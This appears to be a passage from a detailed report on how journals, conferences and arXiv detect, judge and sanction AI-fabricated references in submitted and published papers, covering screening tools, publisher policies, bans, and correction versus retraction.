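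The flagged citations included titles that matched no known publication, broken DOIs, and works attributed to people who had nothing to do with them. Checking 9,000 flags at five minutes each would take 750 hours. The conference's programme chairs said around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations. They rejected the ones found to contain hallucinated references but would not say how many they rejected.

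Without that number, the tool's precision is unknown. But its false-alarm rate can't have been much above 1.3%, the rate if every flag were wrong. This is lower than any rate in the developers' tests. Nobody has reported the tool's recall, however, so it may have achieved this low rate by missing many fabrications.

The flags seem to have been concentrated in a small share of manuscripts. If each submission had about 40 references, there were roughly 17,500 submissions. If the 9,000 flags had been scattered at random, about 7,000 submissions would have had at least one. Only about 1,000 did, with an average of nine flags each.

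One likely explanation is that a badly formatted reference list produces many false flags at once. Another is that the chairs counted only the manuscripts that still looked suspicious after the manual check. If the flags were concentrated in a few manuscripts, a journal can save time by sorting flags by manuscript, because an editor can clear nine flags together if the same formatting fault caused them all.

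The 1,000 manuscripts would be about 6% of the submissions, close to the 5% that Frontiers flags. Both figures suggest that a check at submission can pass about 95% of manuscripts without flagging them, at least if the tool reports only serious problems.

### During editorial review and revision

Editors can also check references as they assess a manuscript, as Johnston does. An editor who knows the field can recognise a real report or regional journal that the databases lack. A manual check needs no new software, but it depends on one person's time and suspicions. The Lancet journals combine the two approaches. Kleinert told 林 that after the automated screening, editors look further into any reference that raises doubts.

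Peer reviewers sometimes find fabricated references too. One commenter on Retraction Watch's report on the audit wrote that they now encounter them weekly when reviewing. But journals can't rely on reviewers to catch them, because most of the hallucinated references that Zhao and colleagues found in preprints were still in the published papers.

A check at submission can't cover references that authors add during revision. Reviewers often ask for more citations, and authors may feel obliged to include them, as Eggleton points out. Authors may also use a chatbot to answer the reviewers or shorten the text, which can introduce fabricated references, as it can during drafting.

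ReviewerZero screens revised manuscripts to catch problems that arise during revision. A journal without such a tool could compare the old and new reference lists and check only new or changed entries. If a revision adds five references to a list of 40, this takes about an eighth of the work of checking the original list.

### After acceptance

When a journal accepts a paper, the reference list is almost final, and copy-editors and typesetters still have to process every entry. Their software already looks up each reference to link it to its online record, so the journal can check that references exist with little extra effort by reviewing those that get no link.

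Staff may treat a missing link as a production problem. A copy-editor under pressure to finish an issue may ask the author for a replacement reference, or print the entry without a link, and never tell the editor that the work may not exist. Even if the editor finds out, the reviewers have already reviewed the paper and the journal has accepted it. Although checking only at this stage takes the least staff time, more work is wasted than at any earlier stage if the check finds a serious problem.

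A reader who commented on the Retraction Watch report suggested that authors supply only DOIs and that publishers retrieve the other details from Crossref during typesetting. Journals would then never print an invented title for a work with a DOI. But hallucinated references often carry the DOI of a real, unrelated article. The typesetter's software would replace the invented title with the real one, so the journal would print a reference to a real but irrelevant work, and an existence check could no longer detect the problem.

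A better rule is to ask authors for both the DOI and the full reference so that software can compare them. Another commenter noticed that the Lancet letter's own reference list had no DOIs.

### What came before the audit and what came after

| Date | Organisation | What it did or announced | Tests whether works exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Springer Nature | Launched a checker for irrelevant references | No |
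| May 2025 | eWorkflow | Announced Veracity screening of all manuscripts | Yes |
| September 2025 | ScholarOne | Connected to the STM Integrity Hub | Not among the Hub's described functions |
| 2025 | ICLR 2026 | Had GPTZero screen its submissions | Yes |
| March 2026 | Elsevier | Extended Check Integrity to nearly 2,000 journals | Not mentioned |
| By April 2026 | Frontiers | Screened submissions with an in-house tool | Yes |
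| By April 2026 | IOP Publishing | Screened submissions to all the journals it owns | Yes |
| **7 May 2026** | **The Lancet** | **Published the audit** | |
| May 2026 | Taylor & Francis | Said it was investing in ways to catch problematic citations | Not specified |
| May 2026 | PLOS | Said it was exploring system-wide screening | Not specified |
| July 2026 | The Lancet journals | Described automated screening of submissions; no starting date | Yes |
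| September 2026 | ScholarOne | Announced the integration of Veracity | Yes |
| October 2026 | ScholarOne | Announced the integration of ReviewerZero | Yes |
| November 2026 | Elsevier | Began adding "citation patterns" to Check Integrity | Not mentioned |

The September 2025 entry comes from Silverchair (2025), which announced the Hub's connection along with three other integrity services.

Little in the table suggests that the audit prompted these changes. Several organisations were already testing whether references exist before the audit, and those that announced checks later mostly gave other reasons. Hansen, for instance, attributes the need for Veracity in ScholarOne to growing submission volumes and AI-assisted writing. The audit may have increased demand for such tools, as Molecular Connections evidently hoped when it quoted the figures, but no publisher in the table has said it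 introduced a check because of the audit.

Readers and authors usually can't tell whether a particular journal runs an existence check. Eggleton describes a move in publishing towards "Trust Markers", which would show the checks a journal ran on each manuscript. A useful marker for references would show which version of the reference list the journal checked and whether a person resolved the flags.

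### Blocking or flagging

A submission system could refuse any manuscript with a reference it can't match. At the example journal, this would turn away 55% of sound manuscripts, including many that cite books, reports or regional journals. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would block 4% of sound manuscripts.

The publishers that have explained their procedures have people judge the flags. Springer Nature sends manuscripts with several irrelevant references to its integrity group, Elsevier has specialist analysts, and ScholarOne shows the results to editors. A journal could also show authors any unmatched references during upload and ask for a correction or a link, without blocking submission. Honest authors could then fix most errors before an editor sees the manuscript. The editor should still receive the original results, because otherwise an author could replace an invented reference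 and leave no sign that the rest of the manuscript needs a closer look.

Publishers also have to choose how many suspicious references trigger a manual check. Springer Nature's checker raises a flag only if a number of references look irrelevant, which makes sense for finding papers that are fake throughout. The same rule would work badly for checking whether references exist, because 91% of the affected papers in the Lancet audit had only one or two fabricated references. A threshold of three would have missed those papers.

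### Cost for small journals

Small journals have less money for software but also fewer manuscripts. At a 2% false-alarm rate, a journal with 100 submissions a year would need about seven hours to check its flags, or under four if it ran the check after the editor's first reading. A volunteer editor could manage that, though choosing a tool and learning to interpret its results may be harder.

To join the STM Integrity Hub, a publisher has to sign a legal agreement and pay fees based on how many manuscripts it receives, according to STM. STM members can join automatically, while other publishers have to apply. Editors can use Veracity and ReviewerZero through ScholarOne only if their journal uses that system.

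A journal without access to these services can paste each reference list into a free checker such as CheckIfExist and look up the unmatched works by hand. This is reasonable for a journal that receives two new manuscripts a week, and it may be cheaper than changing submission systems. The editor should save the results with the manuscript so that a colleague who handles the revision can see which references are already verified.

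### Confidentiality

Manuscripts under review are confidential, so a journal has to know where a reference checker sends manuscript data. The Frontiers guide for handling editors, *AIRA Review Guide*, forbids reviewers from uploading any manuscript content to external AI tools. A Frontiers reviewer who doubts a reference can still search for its title, but should not paste the reference list into an outside chatbot.

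STM describes the Hub as a protected environment designed to comply with data privacy and competition law. Journals can also deal directly with a supplier, but they should find out whether the company stores manuscripts, passes them to another company's language model or uses them for training.

An existence check needs only the reference list, while a claim check also needs the text around each citation. For an existence check, a journal can send an outside service the list and withhold the rest of the manuscript. The list can still reveal the topic, and sometimes the authors, if they cite their own work heavily. For particularly sensitive manuscripts, the journal can avoid sending out even the list by running a program such as HalluCiteChecker on its own computer.

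## What editors do when a submitted manuscript cites works that cannot be found

Most flags are false alarms, so an editor should first check whether the flagged work exists. If it doesn't seem to, the editor asks the author about it, considers how much of the manuscript depends on it, decides what to do and records why. Journals differ most in what they decide, from requesting a correction to banning the authors for a year.

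### Confirming the flag

Nature's journalists tried the link or DOI first, then searched the web and then the cited journal's archive, stopping as soon as they found the work. An editor can do the same, comparing the DOI, title, authors and place of publication each time, as Badalova and Mayr recommend.

Small mismatches in a reference are usually harmless. Tay took 100 references from two AI search tools for researchers and ran them through a checker, which marked seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real works. The causes included titles that had changed between versions, missing DOIs and badly formatted author names. An editor who finds that the cited work exists can leave such errors to the copy-editor.

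Some references will stay in doubt even after a careful search, so a second person should repeat the search before a journal rejects a manuscript over a missing work.

### Asking the author

At the example journal, which receives 1,000 manuscripts a year, about 577 would have at least one flagged reference at a false-alarm rate of 2%. If the editor wrote to all of those authors without checking first, 527 letters would go to people whose references were sound. Checking the flagged references by hand first would reduce the total to about 50 letters, plus a few about references the editor can't confirm or rule out.

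The most useful request is for a copy of the cited work or a link to its record at a publisher or library. An author who has read the work can usually supply one, even if it is a thesis or an article in a regional journal that no database covers. Asking how the reference got into the manuscript is less useful, because authors plead carelessness, as Eggleton found, and editors can seldom disprove it.

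Chris Graf of Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that some authors could document where the references in a published paper had gone wrong, for example in a translation tool, and show that the rest of the paper was reliable. An author with a submitted manuscript could do the same by sending the untranslated draft with the correct references.

The author should also recheck the whole list, because the checker may have missed other fabricated references. The editor should then check the replacements in the corrected list, since they may also come from a chatbot.

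### Judging how much depends on the missing work

An invented reference does more harm when a paper's results depend on it. If a systematic review combines the results of ten trials and one doesn't exist, nobody can trust the combined result. If the introduction to a sleep study cites a non-existent article to show that insomnia is common, the author can find a real source and the results don't change.

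David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and Mohammad Hosseini make a similar distinction in a March 2026 paper that Naddaf and Quill describe. They propose that references to non-existent works in reviews and bibliometric studies (statistical analyses of publications) should count as research misconduct if the references serve as data that directly support the findings, because the author has then fabricated data.

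The number of fabricated references also matters, but it is better evidence of the manuscript's reliability than of the author's intent. Using a chatbot carelessly just once can fill a whole list with fabricated references, while a dishonest author may need to invent only one. Most affected papers in the Lancet audit had only one or two, so a journal's rule for such papers will decide most of its cases.

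### What publishers do with the manuscript

Most of the rules below come from statements that publishers and editors gave Naddaf and Quill for their April 2026 article. The British Educational Research Association (BERA), whose journals use Wiley's publishing platform, explained its practice to Grove for *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (2026). The Journal of Science Communication (JCOM) set out its rule in an editorial.

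| Publisher or journal | Response to a hallucinated reference in a submission |
|---|---|
| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor issues |
| BERA | Editors may reject the article or ask for corrections, depending on the severity and context of the errors |
| Taylor & Francis, Sage | Can reject the submission; may allow a revision when the findings still hold and nothing points to wider misconduct |
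| The Lancet journals | Reject the manuscript |
| JCOM | Rejects or withdraws the manuscript at any stage of review |
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Bars the authors from resubmitting the work |

Rejection and withdrawal have much the same effect, since both leave the authors free to try another journal. Alison Johnston's rule at the *Review of International Political Economy* also bars authors from resubmitting the manuscript there, though they can presumably still submit other work. Her rule is stricter than that of the journal's publisher, Taylor & Francis.

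The milder rules leave editors a lot of discretion. Two editors at Sage could agree that a manuscript contains one invented reference and reach different decisions without breaking the rule. A journal can make decisions more consistent by telling authors in advance which cases it will send back for correction and which it will reject.

Whatever the editor decides, the journal's file should contain the reference as the author wrote it, where and when the journal searched for the cited work, the author's reply and the reason for the decision. If the author appeals, another editor can then repeat the search. The journal also needs this record to enforce a ban on resubmission, because a different editor may handle the manuscript if it is resubmitted under a new title.

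One journal's record of a rejected manuscript doesn't help other journals unless it shares that record. Retraction Watch reported on a paper that one journal had rejected for AI use and fake references. Another journal published it nearly unchanged, and a former peer reviewer came across it there and raised concerns.

### ACL 2026 rejects papers it had accepted

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) holds one of the main conferences on computer processing of language. The chairs of its 2026 conference rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted, because the papers cited works that don't exist.

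In January 2026, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) gave the organisers some warning. It reported nearly 300 papers with hallucinated references at ACL and two related conferences in 2024 and 2025, almost all from 2025. Sakai and colleagues partly blame the pressure on reviewers, who often have to judge many papers on unfamiliar topics in a short time and may have their own submissions rejected if they are late.

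Reviewers for the 2026 conference noticed many non-existent references, and the organisers rejected those submissions. The rest were found during the last check of the final versions. ACL said in a statement that the chairs could use an automated system at this stage because the papers were about to be published and no longer had to be anonymous. Programme chairs and senior area chairs, who oversee the reviewing in each subject, then checked every flagged citation by hand.

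That manual check was essential. David Jurgens, one of the four programme chairs who signed the statement, also wrote HalRef, the checker for ACL-format papers that wrongly flagged 75% of the sound references in Badalova and Mayr's test. The statement doesn't name the system the chairs used. If they used HalRef or something like it, rejecting papers on its flags alone would have thrown out many sound papers.

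The chairs rejected the papers partly because they consider a citation a formal assertion that two works are related, so inventing one compromises the whole document. Another reason was that other authors may copy an invented reference and spread it through the literature. The chairs also ruled that a non-existent reference breaks ACL's ethics policy whether a person or a language model wrote it, because authors must confirm by hand that every source exists and is relevant.

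They expressed regret, knowing that some authors might already have made travel plans. ACL's executive later decided that the affected papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process. The statement doesn't mention banning the authors.

The late check also wasted the time reviewers had spent on more than 100 papers that the conference then rejected. The organisers could have caught some of these papers earlier, without risking anonymity, by running a program such as HalluCiteChecker on their own computers when the manuscripts came in.

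The blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) reports that an independent analysis found hallucinated references in at least 53 papers accepted for the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. NeurIPS could no longer reject the papers because the meeting was already over. Its board said that it was "actively monitoring developments", which the post interprets as uncertainty about what to do.

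### arXiv bans authors for a year

On 14 May 2026, a week after the Lancet audit appeared, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced on X a stricter penalty than that of any journal above. Authors who submit unchecked AI output will lose the right to post on arXiv for one year. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will post them, the news site 404 Media reported.

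arXiv's ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model wrote. Dietterich's examples include hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note telling the author to fill in a table with real numbers. Tay points out that a slightly wrong publication year isn't the kind of error arXiv is targeting.

At arXiv, a detection program flags suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about papers already posted, according to the physics magazine CERN Courier (2026). The Next Web reported that the relevant section chair must confirm the evidence before arXiv imposes a ban. Dietterich told Nature that moderators will consider authors' appeals.

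arXiv may apply its peer-review requirement less strictly than the announcement suggested. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier in July that authors can ask for reinstatement after the year is over. In "a number of cases", depending on the reason for the ban, arXiv will ask for work that has passed peer review, and it typically lifts the restriction after three such submissions. Tay notes that Dietterich posted the terms in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page, so authors have had to rely on interviews for such details.

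Co-authors usually share the penalty, because arXiv holds everyone listed on a paper responsible for its content, except people who never agreed to be listed. Adding someone without their knowledge is itself serious misconduct, and Sigurðsson said that arXiv would generally refer such cases to the institutions concerned. arXiv also would not suspend thousands of physicists over one paper from a large collaboration. It would expect the collaboration to find and discipline the member who posted the paper, and it might suspend that member too.

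Dietterich defends the ban by arguing that readers "can't trust anything in the paper" if its authors left such obvious errors. He told Nature that arXiv had already been penalising breaches of its code of conduct but had only recently standardised its sanctions for AI misuse. He said it was publicising them as a deterrent.

Anna Abalkina, who studies research integrity at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed arXiv's ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). She saw it as aimed mainly at paper mills and noted that legitimate authors can appeal. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubted that arXiv could enforce it, because staff would have to judge every case and answer every appeal. If they pursue only a few cases, other authors will have little reason to change their habits.

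The numbers support Richardson. Zhao and colleagues estimated that there were 3,353 hallucinated references on arXiv for August 2025. If each affected paper had two, arXiv would have had about 1,700 cases to judge from that month alone. arXiv is also growing fast, and its monthly submissions first exceeded 30,000 in March 2026.

A few bans could do some good if a few people cause much of the trouble. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nature that he has "informal evidence" that this is true of low-quality AI content in general. Bans may do less to reduce hallucinated references, which Zhao and colleagues found spread thinly across many papers.

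### What the common standards require

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). The 2025 recommendations cover authors' responsibility for their references, and the ICMJE added a section on AI in January 2026. An author therefore can't excuse an invented reference by blaming the software.

The JAMA Network, which publishes JAMA and other medical journals, updated its AI policy for authors in August 2026. Authors are responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, "whether AI generated or assisted or produced solely by humans", according to the announcement quoted in NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026).

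The policy also bars authors from using AI to generate or format references, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), a summary whose author used AI to research and organise it. Authors should use ordinary reference-management software instead, but they may use AI to search the literature if they disclose this and verify the results.

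JAMA bans the use of AI to format references, although IOP Publishing allows it. Some evidence supports JAMA's caution, since only about half of the AI-written bibliography entries in Rao and Callison-Burch's test were entirely correct. But an editor can't tell from a finished list which software formatted it, so the rule works mainly as advice to honest authors. Because journals' rules differ, these authors need to read the policy of each journal they submit to.

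The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, held a forum on 22 June 2026 called "When citation integrity is questioned". The forum covered irrelevant, erroneous, mismatched and fabricated references, according to AcademicJobs' *Understanding the COPE Forum and Its Focus on Citation Practices*.

COPE seems to leave editors a good deal of freedom. In a dispute over a published article with three fake references, it wrote that taking no action "falls within the scope of editorial decision making", according to an e-mail quoted by the complainant, Vainker (2026), in *The Committee on Publication Ethics*. If COPE tolerates inaction after publication, it is unlikely to require a particular response to a submission.

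### How strict a journal should be

Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College in Massachusetts, thinks a one-year ban is far too harsh. He told Grove that listing a hallucinated reference is like driving three miles an hour over the speed limit, which deserves a ticket and not "the death penalty". Economics papers pass back and forth between several authors, which leads to errors, and Miller thinks it is unreasonable to expect every author to check every citation. He also argues that hallucinated references do little damage because they are "so obviously wrong".

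That last argument doesn't fit the evidence, since journals printed most of the hallucinated references that Zhao and colleagues tracked from preprints to publication. Miller's point about co-authors is stronger. One author can damage a reference list that another compiled carefully, and arXiv would normally ban both.

David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University known for work on research integrity, sees hallucinated references as an easy way to spot bad papers. He asks how anyone can trust authors to check their data if they don't check their references. Dietterich reasons the same way. Graf supports this view with his finding that hallucinated references more often reflect broader problems with a paper than an isolated accident. But his finding comes from cases a publisher investigated, which may be worse than average. A better test would compare the data in papers with and without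 fabricated references.

Stephen Vainker, the complainant in the COPE case, is a teacher and independent researcher who looks for hallucinated references in education journals. He told Grove that citing nonexistent works shows that authors are "just throwing in references without reading the work", and that a one-year ban should be the minimum.

If a cited work never existed, the author can't have read it. But a translation or formatting tool can also garble a reference to a real work that the author knows well. Both references may look equally false to an editor, who therefore has good reason to ask for a copy of the work before choosing a penalty. An author who can produce it has made a reference error, while one who can't has cited something unread, even if a chatbot added the reference during the last round of polishing.

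For comparison, a US appeals court suspended two lawyers for six months after they repeatedly filed briefs citing hallucinated cases. arXiv's ban lasts twice as long and applies to a first offence, although losing access to a preprint server does less damage to a career than losing the right to appear in court. Sholto David, who looks for errors in published research, told Grove that arXiv's policy "seems reasonable at first glance". But he worries that harsh sanctions in general could punish people unfairly, especially students.

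Severe penalties may also deter fewer authors than consistent checks would. Vainker doubts that many authors still fear getting caught, and a longer ban won't change that if arXiv rarely imposes it. A journal that checks every manuscript and returns those with invented references gives authors a more immediate reason to check their own reference lists.

### Intent and misconduct

An editor can reject a manuscript without finding its author guilty of misconduct. The publisher PLOS says that misconduct requires intent, and that institutions should judge it. Sanders, who sets a lower threshold, thinks that hallucinated references might amount to misconduct if they are repeated and show "intentionality or recklessness". US rules for federally funded research also include recklessness but exclude honest error. Under those rules, an author who pastes in a chatbot's references without looking at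 any of them might be reckless, while one whose translation tool changed a title probably wouldn't be.

An editor will have difficulty telling these authors apart. Sanders points out that universities have access to documents that journals don't, and wants investigation committees to consist only of experts from outside the accused researchers' institutions. A journal should consider writing to the university if an author keeps submitting invented references, gives an explanation that turns out to be false, or cites invented works as the source of data for the findings. Resnik and Hosseini would call the last of these misconduct.

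In other cases, the editor can reject the manuscript for unreliable references without judging the author's intent. JCOM does this and describes its rejections as "not punitive". The decision letter should list the missing works and the searches that failed to find them, and should not guess at the author's motives.

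## Papers already published: correction, retraction and warning flags

Checking references at submission does not correct papers already published. When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 papers with fabricated references. About 45 had a correction, a retraction or another notice. After the audit came out, Topaz told the Indian news site ThePrint that the papers "remain in the literature without correction", but he was repeating the February figure, and nobody appears to have published a new count.

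The team looked for publisher action in the Retraction Watch Database and elsewhere. Retraction Watch considers its database the most comprehensive source on retractions, but doesn't try to cover all corrections or expressions of concern (notices that alert readers to a possible problem with a paper). The team may therefore have missed some corrections. Even if it missed 100, publishers would still have taken no action on about 95% of the papers.

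### What happens after a complaint

Publishers have since acted on individual papers, usually after somebody complained. In one case, Google Scholar alerted Guillaume Cabanac, the computer scientist who looks for fabricated papers, that the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. The cited title resembled a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac reported it on PubPeer in January 2026, and the journal corrected the reference in March, according to Naddaf and Quill. The paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices, and its co-author Brett Duane said the bad reference did not affect the conclusions.

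The *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* has been much slower. In November 2025 it published an article that criticised PubPeer as vulnerable to misuse. Five of the article's 17 references don't seem to exist, and one of them credits Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, with a 2019 Nature article that he never wrote. According to Retraction Watch, the publisher flagged the paper that month (*Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference*, 2025), but the journal still had not updated it a year later (*A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference*, 2026). The paper's last author is also the journal's editor-in-chief.

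Journal editors wrote the problem papers in two other recent cases. In May 2026 the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an opinion piece on attacks on academic freedom. Retraction Watch found that at least nine of its 31 references cited non-existent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors. The editors could not explain the errors, and Taylor & Francis retracted the piece (Retraction Watch, *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references*, 2026).

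The other case involves Piotr Zmijewski, editor-in-chief of *Biology of Sport*. A PubPeer commenter found 16 references to non-existent works in one of his papers in the journal and two in another. The journal will correct them, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*. Zmijewski denied using AI and said he would fix the references himself.

The paper with 16 non-existent references gets a correction, while the one with about nine bad references was retracted. The two publishers may have had good reasons, but a journal is badly placed to judge its own editor. An Elsevier computing journal dealt with this problem in October 2026, when it retracted 13 papers, four of them by a former editor-in-chief, over suspicious authorship changes and irrelevant citations. In ten of the 13 cases, an outside expert acting as ethics adviser requested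 the retraction.

*Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted an article that falsely cited six scholars. It went beyond its duty when its editor-in-chief wrote to them on 31 March 2026 to apologise and tell them about the retraction. One of them, Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, told Retraction Watch that she suspects most hallucinated citations are never discovered (*Above and beyond*, 2026). Such letters take little effort and let scholars warn others that they never wrote the works in question.

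Fake references often come to light only because a reader wants to read the cited work. An ecologist reading a 2024 book on restoring biodiversity tried to look up a study on rewilding and found no trace of it. Wiley is now investigating the chapter that cited it, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references* (2026). The ecologist asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation from the chapter's authors. Retraction Watch also reported that a librarian checked all 14 references in the bowel surgery article after a colleague could not find two of them, and that 12 did not exist.

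Complaints also take a long time to produce results. According to PubPeer statistics reported by Retraction Watch in November 2026, 20,784 papers had drawn comments before their retraction, and the median wait from first comment to retraction was ten months. That excludes commented papers that nobody has retracted, so the typical wait is longer. Judging by the audit's yearly rates, most of its 2,810 papers appeared in 2025 or later. Many would still have been awaiting a decision in February 2026 even if a reader had complained on the day of publication. The 98.4% is therefore better evidence that few of these papers had been noticed than that publishers refused to act.

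### How a fabricated reference spreads

While a paper stays uncorrected, other authors can copy its fabricated references. Each copy makes the invented work look more real to people who find it listed in Google Scholar, and more likely to pass checkers that accept a work if enough records cite it.

A false claim can also spread without anyone copying the fabricated reference. Suppose a review says that a surgical technique halves the infection rate, and cites an invented trial. A guideline then cites the review for that claim. Because the review is real, the guideline's reference passes an existence check, and the claim seems to have a respectable source. Somebody would have to trace the claim back to the trial to discover the problem.

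Both routes matter most in medicine. The University of Eastern Finland says that some of the fabricated citations have spread to other articles, including systematic reviews that guide patient care. It gives no numbers and does not make clear whether later authors copied the invented references or cited the papers that contain them.

Citing a paper to criticize it still adds to its citation count. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report noticed that the Lancet letter's reference list includes one of the papers with fabricated references, and that nobody had cited that paper before.

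Correcting one paper doesn't correct others that copied its fabricated reference. The journal should search for the invented title elsewhere and tell the editors of any paper that repeats it. This search is often possible because Crossref makes many papers' reference lists available, including those of some paywalled papers. A list of known fabrications helps here because a copied reference usually keeps the same title. Such a list helps in few other situations, since language models rarely invent the same title twice.

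Topaz told Retraction Watch that the contamination of the literature "does not go away when the AI gets better".

### Screening a back catalogue

The audit asks publishers to look for affected papers without waiting for complaints. A publisher could do it like this:

1. Take the reference lists from the structured files it already holds for its published papers. Start with papers from mid-2024 onwards, when the rise began, and with reviews.
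2. Look up each identifier and compare the titles. Then search by title for every reference that has no match, including those without a PMID, which the audit skipped.
3. Have a person confirm each suspected fabrication. If the supposed author of the missing work is alive and reachable, one e-mail may settle the matter.
4. Ask the authors of the citing paper for a copy of the work and a recheck of the whole list.
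5. Publish an expression of concern if the investigation will take months.
6. Correct or retract the paper, then look for other papers that copied the reference.

Using structured files also avoids the false alarms that come from misread PDFs.

Suppose a publisher has 100,000 papers to screen, with 40 references each. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 4,000 false flags, which staff could clear in about 330 hours at five minutes each. A rate of 2% would produce 80,000 and take about 6,700 hours, or four people working for a year. The computing would cost only about $4,000 at the four cents a paper that Russinovich and colleagues reported.

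Deciding what to do with the affected papers may take longer than finding them. At the 1.6% rate in Nature's sample, the publisher would have 1,600 affected papers. If each took three hours of letters, assessment and drafting, the work would take 4,800 hours. Three hours is a guess, and probably too low for a paper whose authors object.

No large publisher appears to have announced systematic screening of this kind. According to Naddaf and Quill, all five publishers in Nature's analysis said they would investigate the publications it flagged, and Taylor & Francis was already looking into some of them. But outsiders found those cases in a small sample.

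Volunteers have come closest to a systematic search. Michał Wójcik, who recently finished a PhD in neuroscience in Berlin, samples references from Crossref and uses his own programs to find mismatched details. By April 2026 he had found more than 500 papers with dead or mismatched DOIs, checked them by hand and reported them on PubPeer. Some of these papers may contain only reference errors.

### Retract or correct?

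Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, the former journal editors who wrote the commentary published with the audit, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They hold authors responsible for the whole paper, and argue that retractions might make others check their references more carefully.

David Resnik told Retraction Watch that the decision to retract a paper should depend on the role the fabricated citation plays in supporting the results. Topaz agrees. He would retract a paper if fabricated references were central to its conclusions, but he thinks "correction and transparency" would be more proportionate for one or two incidental ones.

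*Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) addresses the separate question of misconduct under US federal rules. Those rules define fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. A citation isn't normally data, but the US Office of Management and Budget defines research data as the recorded facts that scientists accept as necessary to validate findings. Resnik and Hosseini argue that citations meet this definition in review articles and bibliometric studies.

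In one example, a review of a drug's side effects finds a particular reaction in five of its 100 cited articles, but a chatbot invented all five. Only 5% of the references are fabricated, yet the finding rests entirely on them. An editor who looked only at the number of bad references would probably choose a correction rather than a retraction.

To count as provable misconduct, the fabrication must also depart significantly from accepted practice, and the researcher must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. US health research rules define recklessness as "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". Resnik and Hosseini argue that an author who uses a chatbot without checking its output meets that standard, because chatbots are so well known to invent citations. An author who checked the output, as Topaz says he did, but missed an invented citation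 would presumably not meet it.

Their argument works best for systematic reviews, which collect studies by a stated method and draw results from them. Many other reviews cite some papers as evidence and others as background, so an editor would still have to check how each missing reference was used.

Resnik and Hosseini concede that the federal definition was probably written without citations in mind, but they argue that existing rules often have to cover new technology. They answer the objection that universities would be overwhelmed with allegations by saying that only some hallucinated references would qualify and that they aren't asking universities to audit old papers. But if publishers screen their back catalogues, they will find cases whether or not universities want to look for them.

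Two papers show where the rules lead to different decisions. The 2025 cancer paper from the audit had 18 fabricated references out of the 30 the team could check. The *International Dental Journal* paper had one garbled reference, treated here as a fabrication for the test.

| Rule | 18 fabricated references out of 30 | One incidental fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|
| Bauchner and Rivara: retract whenever a reference is fabricated | Retract | Retract |
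| Topaz and Resnik: decide by the reference's role | Retract | Correct |
| Resnik and Hosseini: misconduct if references serve as data and the author was reckless | Possible misconduct, if the university can prove both | No misconduct, but correct the reference |

The cancer paper is the easy case, and Retraction Watch reports that Topaz gave it as an example of one to retract. A correction would hardly be possible, because replacing 18 sources would mean reading the new ones and rewriting whatever the old ones supposedly supported, which amounts to writing another paper.

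The strict rule would remove the dental paper's calculation, which nobody has challenged. It would also make retraction depend on the fine distinction between a reference error and a fabrication. The garbled title resembled a real preprint, so one editor might correct the reference while another might retract the whole paper. Even the audit's reviewers sometimes disagreed about such cases.

An editor can apply the strict rule without knowing the subject, authors can't argue that a reference was unimportant, and publishers would spend much less time judging individual papers. One commenter on the Retraction Watch report called fabricated citations clear evidence that the authors had neither read the cited works nor written the paper. Another replied that authors have long cited real papers that don't support their claims, or left out work that contradicts them, and asked whether journals should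 retract those papers too. It is hard to defend a rule that punishes one invented background reference more severely than a deliberate misreading of a real study.

Applying the strict rule to publications from 2025 alone would also mean more than 110,000 retractions, based on Nature's estimate of how many contain invalid references. That is nearly twice the 59,843 papers that journals retracted between October 2012 and November 2026, according to Retraction Watch. Most of these new retractions would concern papers with one or two bad references, so readers could no longer assume that a retraction meant the findings were unreliable.

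Deciding by role is fairer, but it needs firm limits so that publishers don't correct every paper. A journal could retract by default if the missing works supply data for the findings, or if so many are missing that the paper's argument no longer has adequate support. The second limit would cover opinion pieces, which have no data. The journal could correct the rest if the authors can explain the error and have rechecked the list. An expression of concern is a useful first step. Cabanac told Naddaf and Quill that publishers should issue one promptly and then decide between correction and retraction, even though he thinks a paper with hallucinated citations shouldn't be in the literature at all.

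### What a correction should contain

Hosseini wants a public correction of an invented reference even if the findings are unaffected and the authors disclosed their use of AI. A journal could instead replace the reference online without telling anyone, as some journals have already done with other errors. Resnik and Hosseini warn against these "stealth corrections" because outsiders then can't trace the problem or hold careless authors to account. Authors who had copied the invented reference also wouldn't learn that it was false.

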